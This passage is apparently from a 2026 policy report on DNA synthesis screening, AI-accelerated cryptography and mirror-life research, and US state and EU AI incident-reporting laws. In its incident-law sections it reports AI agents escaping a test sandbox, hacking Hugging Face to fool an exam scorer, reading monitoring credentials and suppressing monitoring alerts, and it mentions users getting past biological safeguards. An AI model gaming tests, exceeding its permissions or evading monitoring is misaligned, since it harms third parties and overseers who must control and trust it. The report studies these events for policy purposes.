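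With reporting, the police would probably know about an attacker after his first attempt. Sentinel Bio's staff also want policies that keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. This conflicts somewhat with the new American policy, because its published list of approved suppliers also shows which ones are not on it.

Customers could also buy abroad. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would apply to foreign companies that sell to people in the United States. Hopkins expects such conditions to spread screening worldwide, because few large suppliers would give up the American market. These conditions would not affect a supplier that sells only to customers in other countries. A pathogen made in those countries could still reach the United States, so the British and European laws also matter to Americans.

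### Screening and safeguards inside AI models

The refusals and filters that limit hacking can also stop biological misuse at the advice stage. They fail in different situations from DNA screening:

| Situation | Safeguards in the AI model | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker asks a closed model to help plan an attack | Can block the request and alert the developer | Cannot act until an order arrives |
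| An attacker uses an open-weight model without safeguards | No effect | Can stop the order |
| A trained biologist needs no help from AI | No effect | Can stop the order |
| An attacker starts from a natural pathogen and orders no DNA | Can refuse to advise | No effect |
| An attacker finds a supplier that does not screen | Can refuse to advise | No effect |
| An attacker has AI design an unlisted sequence | Can refuse, if the design tool has safeguards | May miss it |

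DNA suppliers usually have better evidence than AI developers about who their customers are. They have a delivery address, a payment and often an employer they can telephone, whereas an AI developer may have only an email address and a plausible story. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including its blocks on certain regions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their questions alone would not have shown whether they were dangerous.

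An AI developer can intervene much earlier than a DNA supplier, and can notice someone who asks about spreading a disease as well as making it. But clever wording can defeat the developer's safeguards. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past ChatGPT's protections on biology. The reward helps OpenAI repair its own models but doesn't make open-weight models safer, so screening DNA orders becomes more important as open-weight models improve.

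The current American screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but generally not on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. As with hacking, AI companies themselves choose most of the protections inside their models.

Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, because people can alter microbes in many ways without ordering DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

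## New technologies from AI research: encryption attacks and mirror bacteria

Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, but the White House did not make DNA screening a condition of federal grants until 2024. A 22-year delay is tolerable while dangerous technologies arrive slowly. If AI made research ten times faster, as much science would happen in those 22 years as previously happened in 220.

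In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, producing new weapons among other technologies, and that governments should prepare for this. They think such an acceleration is more likely than not this century and may well begin within ten years.

### The arithmetic of faster research

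Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate, the research effort AI can supply grows more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 25-fold a year, as developers buy more chips, train better models and run them more cheaply. If AI currently did a hundredth as much research as people, at that rate it would do about a quarter as much after one year and about six times as much after two.

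Progress would rise more slowly than effort, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If progress rose with the square root of effort, research would need 100 times the effort to go ten times as fast. AI could supply that much effort about a year and a half after it matched human researchers. Even if AI's growth slowed to a doubling each year, this would take less than seven years.

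Critics doubt that thinking is what holds research back. Suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on work that AI cannot hurry, such as growing cells or recruiting patients, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / [*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*]

If *w* is 0.3 and *k* is 100, the project speeds up by a factor of only 3.3. A tenfold speedup requires *w* to be below 0.1, however good the AI is.

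Checking AI's ideas may be the slow part, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats this as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, an AI system that helped identify a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin did in hours what usually takes a team weeks or months, but researchers still have to test the drug in patients, which usually takes years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would add that hospitals and regulators take time to change after the science is finished.

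MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The paper accepts that AI will speed up such research but is ambivalent about claims that the speedup will be this large.

Much of this disagreement goes away when each field is considered separately. *w* is large in biology but close to zero in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is one of the faster fields. HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos, in 60 hours of work, found an attack that Anthropic says effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

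MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that governments should prepare even if the forecast is uncertain, because much of the preparation is cheap and a government that waits for certainty will be too late. They call this problem the "evidence dilemma". The argument is persuasive for an inventory of the encryption each computer uses, since that costs little and is useful even if the forecast is wrong, but less so for a ban on research that might lead to new medicines.

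### The lattice results

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that someone might be tapping. Most such connections use RSA or elliptic curves, which are safe as long as nobody can solve certain problems in arithmetic, such as finding the factors of a huge number. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one, but NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements that should resist such a machine. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

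ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. On graph paper, anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows a fast way to do this without a convenient description of the grid, which the secret key in effect supplies. To keep keys short, both schemes use structured lattices, which are described by numbers that follow a repeating pattern. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit this pattern.

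On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an unreleased Claude model had found, with computer-checked proofs. One describes a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern in structured lattice systems. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, including unstructured ones, which are slower but have no such pattern.

The attack is a theoretical advance because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than researchers had believed. If *n* is the size of each repeating block, the number of steps grows roughly like *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *c* is a constant. Researchers had believed the growth was more like 2^*n*. With *c* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 increases the first formula from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, and the second from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

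The attack's constants are so large that it is useless at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation, and even those are well out of reach. The new attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, but the stronger versions of both standards use more blocks and keep *n* at 256.

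The review group is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic showed several of them the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They expect somebody to improve the attack soon and do not know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. They still advise organisations to continue the switch, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources. They recommend using the strongest version of each standard that an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken method is easy to replace.

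On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Anthropic is slightly more cautious and says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Two weeks is very little time to check four research papers by hand, but computers had checked the proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems. They used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would require. The decision to publish in full was also fairly easy, because criminals cannot use the attack, while engineers who are still choosing new encryption can take it into account. The panel wants AI companies to also report which systems resisted attack and how extensively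 their models tested them. Otherwise, outsiders would see only the failures and could not tell which systems deserve more trust.

### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods.

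In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the announcement was not about the lattice papers, although many people assumed it was. The companies have told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

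Neither the companies nor the government has named the weak algorithms. Soghoian (2026) collects the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. A source Schneier considers reliable named the same curves to him. So secrecy has probably hidden how the attack works better than which algorithms it breaks, but people who need to know which systems to fix first still have to rely on rumour.

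Switching encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years and a working attack arrives in *z* years, then some data will become readable too early whenever

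*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, switching to new encryption will take three years, and an attack that breaks its current encryption is ten years away. Records it sends just before the switch is complete will become readable 13 years too early. If AI brings the attack forward to two years from now, spies can read the hospital's messages as it sends them during the last year before the switch, so those records are exposed for the full 20 years. Finishing the switch in one year would prevent the live spying, but the last records sent under the old encryption would still be exposed for 19 years.

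Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Most organisations have fewer engineers. Soghoian warns that a hurried change can take important systems down, and he would prefer clear public information from NIST to a panic.

### The pause on code-breaking research

The US government has also tried to slow the research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News and based on two anonymous sources. The agency is considering security clearances for people who do such work, limits on what customers' models can find, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce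 them.

One argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack until someone has found it, and each new attack gives the companies another secret to guard while the old encryption is still in use. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions.

But other countries can do the same mathematics. One of the sources said that the pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The AI companies' joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing honest research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

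The NSA is also an awkward choice to review such findings, because breaking codes is part of its job and it may want some weaknesses left unfixed so it can exploit them. NIST or a mixed panel would have less of a conflict of interest. Foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the US government classified those results.

A general pause does the most damage if it covers the new standards, because much of the world is about to adopt them and flaws are far easier to fix before adoption. The weakness in HAWK did almost no harm because nobody depended on HAWK yet.

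### Why scientists fear mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Mirror bacteria are still hypothetical, though chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA.

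To fight an infection, the body usually has to recognise a microbe's molecules, cut its proteins into pieces and display the pieces to immune cells. The enzymes that do the cutting fit ordinary proteins and would mostly fail on mirror ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium either, so it might multiply in people, animals and plants with few natural checks.

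A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, since most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a designer might engineer the bacterium to digest some that do. Nobody knows how well it would grow outside a laboratory, and scientists want to avoid releasing one to find out.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they weren't dangerous, and that funders should not support attempts. They thought it would take at least a decade to build one. Some of them had a professional interest in going ahead, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it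 up.

Other scientists largely accepted the conclusion about living cells. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that almost everyone agrees. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

Scientists agree much less about where research towards mirror bacteria should stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body's enzymes would break them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping this research because of an organism that is still a distant prospect.

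### The American funding ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, states that some research should not take place anywhere. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy bars federal money for seven kinds of biological research and for work on mirror life. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new life science grants for up to five years. No government had banned mirror life by law when the 虎嗅网 report appeared in September.

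CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, with a government board to review doubtful proposals. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a rich donor could pay for a mirror cell in the United States without breaking it. Officials will look into extending it to those laboratories.

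Most of the criticism concerns other parts of the policy. The policy mainly targets gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about the consequences of each project. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the result could be too loose or too strict. Gronvall believes the policy is meant to scare people away from infectious disease research altogether. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

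A separate rule on mirror life would have been easier to defend. It could forbid attempts to build a living mirror cell without restricting tuberculosis laboratories. The White House instead put the mirror-life restriction, which most specialists support, in the same policy as one that many oppose. That makes it vulnerable to the dispute over the other restriction, and a later president who scrapped the policy would remove both.

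The timing has been good so far. The policy came 19 months after the *Science* warning, which described an obstacle expected to take at least ten years to overcome. AI will shorten that period, but perhaps not by much. If, for illustration, 60% of the time goes to laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, ten years would shrink to no less than six. Robots that ran experiments around the clock would lower that limit. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not restrict the use of AI in biology but sets up an interagency group to monitor it. That group should track laboratory automation as closely as it tracks AI models.

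### Choosing a restraint

The two technologies call for different measures, mainly because an attack on encryption requires only computers and has a known remedy, while a mirror bacterium would take years of laboratory work to create and has no known remedy.

| Measure | What it needs to work | Attacks on encryption | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Expert reviewers with no stake in the answer | Worked for the lattice papers | Has to happen before the experiment |
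| Delayed publication | A repair that will be ready in time | Helps for some months | Can slow imitators, but no repair is coming |
| Funding conditions | Researchers who depend on the funder | Weak, since AI companies pay for their own work | Strong at universities, absent elsewhere |
| Moratorium | Few capable groups, and work that is hard to hide | Hard to enforce abroad | The best fit |
| Defences first | A defence that protects nearly everyone | The best fit | Drugs might protect people, but not forests |

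How long publication should be delayed depends on how soon somebody else will make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can too. If, for illustration, outsiders had a 10% chance of finding them each month, the secret would have a 53% chance of lasting six months, long enough for the two companies to finish most of their switch, but only about a 2% chance of lasting three years. A hospital that needs three years to switch would probably gain more from learning which of its systems to replace first than from the delay.

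This is a reason to name the weak algorithms fairly soon and keep the method secret for longer. Naming them would show attackers where to look, but experts have already guessed the target from official advice.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that governments should build several layers of defence against AI-made biological weapons before anyone has shown that such weapons work. Her warning follows experiments in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses. Vaccines and better hospitals would help against an engineered virus, because the immune system can learn to recognise one. These measures would help much less against mirror bacteria, which could also attack crops and wild plants, so preventing their creation makes more sense.

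A moratorium on mirror life would sacrifice little if it covered only living cells, since mirror-image drugs need only the molecules. To last, it would have to cover private laboratories and include China, where some of the leading work on mirror molecules takes place. The July policy may make this harder, because it also cuts off federal money for researchers in China and some other countries, and joint projects are one way scientists learn what their colleagues abroad are building. Governments could also monitor the supplies needed to build mirror cells. Anyone building one would need large amounts of mirror-image DNA, a specialist product with few buyers, and its makers could check customers much as ordinary DNA suppliers do.

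## Incident-reporting laws in the US states and the European Union

In 2026, governments learned about rogue AI agents mostly from company announcements. Incident-reporting laws are meant to make developers report these incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, the first such law for frontier models in the United States, took effect in January 2026. It did not apply to the best-known accident of its first year, the Hugging Face breach, because state officials decided that the breach fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

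### What California requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish basic facts about each new model when they release it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also summarise their risk assessments for the model and publish a safety framework.

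The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the danger. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, but once it publishes them, it breaks the law if it fails to follow them or makes a materially false statement about following them. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years.

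These provisions cover only catastrophic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a model does not pose a catastrophic risk just by repeating a published recipe for a poison.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. The state was most likely to learn about a system like OpenAI's unreleased research model from these summaries, but they cover only dangers the developer has assessed.

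Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. The office must review developers' reports, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a developer or stop a test.

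Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company worried about its reputation might prefer to stay silent and risk the fine.

The state could also find out from employees. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and show the complaints to their directors every quarter.

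The whistleblower protections in California's AI law are weak because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Someone at OpenAI who came across the agents' message board in May while fixing a server might not have qualified. An older California law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but many dangerous practices are legal.

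### The July breach, clause by clause

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents stole credentials and code from Hugging Face, but there is no report that anyone took a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.

Another is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, since it includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm was too small to qualify. Hugging Face had to clean up 41 servers and replace its credentials, which is far less than $1 billion of damage.

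The law also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, but the incident did not count because the victim was a software company and nobody was killed or injured. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents had shut down a hospital's network and a patient had died.

The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception takes place outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest match to what the agents did, since they hacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer of OpenAI's exam and later read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The exam was designed to elicit hacking but not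 deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests does not obviously apply.

OpenAI could answer that an exam scorer measures a model and does not control it, and that cheating on an exam is far from a catastrophe. Others could reply that when about 700 agents join an attack that most of them recognise as outside their assignment, the risk of a catastrophe has clearly risen. The state's decision is defensible, but the clause is vague enough that another official might have decided differently. In practice the developer decides first, because the state cannot review an incident it has not heard about.

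According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in early October that it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is much closer to what the fourth clause describes, although to qualify it would still have to involve deception and a higher risk of catastrophe.

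Researchers usually define incidents more broadly than California does. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Three of California's four categories cover only harm that has already happened, so they are a poor source of early warnings.

### Would a report have come in time?

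If SB 53 had required developers to report any serious uninstructed action by an agent, whether or not it hurt anybody, the benefit would have depended on which event started the reporting period. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Event at OpenAI | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents misusing a server | 12 July | 30 June |
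| 5 July: staff find an unauthorised administrator account | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: staff find Hugging Face's credentials | 4 August | 23 July |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so the state would have learned nothing new from a report about the break-in under either deadline. Only a report due within 72 hours, about what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network in June or early July, could have arrived before the break-in. At that point the agents had not harmed anyone else.

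The Office of Emergency Services would also have needed someone who understood the report and was willing to call OpenAI about it. The office could not have ordered the company to stop, but a question from outside might have led OpenAI to work out why its agents were behaving this way before it restarted the tests on 7 July. The federal guidance of October 2026 addresses such near misses.

### New York and Illinois

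New York and Illinois have copied California's approach, with some changes. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more, but legislators amended it to resemble SB 53. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation that generally favours free markets, compares the three laws. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

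| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| What developers must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but many duties start in 2028 |

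New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadlines are an improvement, but DLA Piper (2026) observes that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. The other two would therefore probably not have covered the July breach either, even if they had been in force.

The audits are the largest difference. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor who read OpenAI's records could have noticed, for example, that staff had no rule for when an alert should stop a test. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will pass a company that promised very little. The Illinois law takes effect in two stages, and the audit requirement comes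 in the second, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits every year from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The 2030 start was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law dropped the requirement. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

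Three states will soon receive confidential reports about the same few companies, and each may see only part of a pattern. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This seems worth doing whatever happens to the definitions, since a small state could learn from the reports without building its own AI office.

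### SB 1047 and the attempts to repair SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The earlier bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. It would have required their developers to set up safety procedures before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Pho recalls that eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis of SB 53.

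Wiener now says the veto was a mistake, and comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 supports him on incident reporting. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Safety incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. After a successful attack on another company, OpenAI could have argued that this risk had not increased, but it would have had a much harder time arguing that it did not have to report the attack than it has under SB 53.

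It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Being able to shut a model down does not help a company that fails to notice what the model is doing, and OpenAI did shut its tests down once it understood what was happening.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request came too late to accomplish much that year because the legislature finished its session on 31 August.

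In the meantime, Newsom issued an order in September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar schemes.

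On 18 November, Newsom released the recommendations his order had called for. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards itself, widen incident reporting, and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These are proposals for new legislation, so SB 53's definition of an incident has not changed.

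Testing during development is the most relevant of these ideas, since the agents escaped during an internal exam. The shutdown power would have made little difference in July. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. OpenAI had not refused to act, because it had not noticed the break-in.

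The proposal also calls for the state's baseline standards to bind all AI companies. If legislators take that literally, a start-up selling a tutoring app could face rules written to guard against rogue hackers. SB 53's thresholds avoid this, and there is no obvious reason to drop them.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for what counts as an incident. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

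A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. One death is enough, and property damage doesn't have to reach a billion dollars. Someone would still have to decide whether the intrusion at Hugging Face did "serious" harm to property.

In 2025 the Commission published a more specific code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report that their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, its report on a serious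 cybersecurity breach would have been due on 25 July.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before these powers began, so the Commission may find it easier to act on how companies have run their tests since 2 August than on the break-in itself.

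### Models that never leave the company

Europe's larger problem is that the Act may not cover the model that did most of the damage. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to tests like OpenAI's.

The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was using its research model in a test and did not plan to release it, so the company has a reasonable claim to at least the second exemption. Under the Act's preamble, the duties also should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

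There are good arguments on the other side. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, and a developer cannot easily describe further tests of a product it sells as pre-sale research. According to the preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The exemption for testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The drafters were thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system, but a test in which agents attack a real company is hard to call a laboratory test.

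Courts will have to settle this, and the text gives developers a real chance of winning on purely internal models. If the Act covers only GPT-5.6 Sol's small share of the activity, the Commission could investigate that share but not the larger one. Europe also has a practical reason to want the wider reading, because companies use their most capable models internally for months before anyone else gets them.

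California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because it applies to frontier models whether or not the developer releases them, and it requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use. It therefore covers the research model, which the EU's law may not, but it requires a report only after something close to a disaster, whereas the EU's law requires reports of lesser harm.

### The investigations

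The reporting laws did not settle OpenAI's duties to the public, so officials have turned to older laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Bonta's two main claims against OpenAI. He alleges that the company deceived the public about how safe its technology was, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also calls it a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with a right everybody shares, in this case to a safe and secure internet. He accuses OpenAI of ignoring chances to prevent the attack and of withholding information from regulators.

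OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed published reports and stronger safeguards. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had break-ins too. But OpenAI's was the largest, and its agents escaped from a closed sandbox.

The claims are also untested. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that states have typically used public nuisance law for harms from products such as guns and opioids. She thinks the breach shows why lawsuits are not enough, because waiting until after the damage is "a losing strategy". She wants rules for testing, mandatory incident reports and outside audits.

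SB 53 offers a narrower way to sue that does not depend on the definition of an incident. If OpenAI promised precautions in its published framework but left them out of its hacking tests, it broke the law even if nobody was hurt. That might be easier for a court to decide than whether a software company is a public nuisance, although the penalty would be small.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting its own investigation. The investigation began over the summer, and the agency is reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that in late October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic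 executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any charges.

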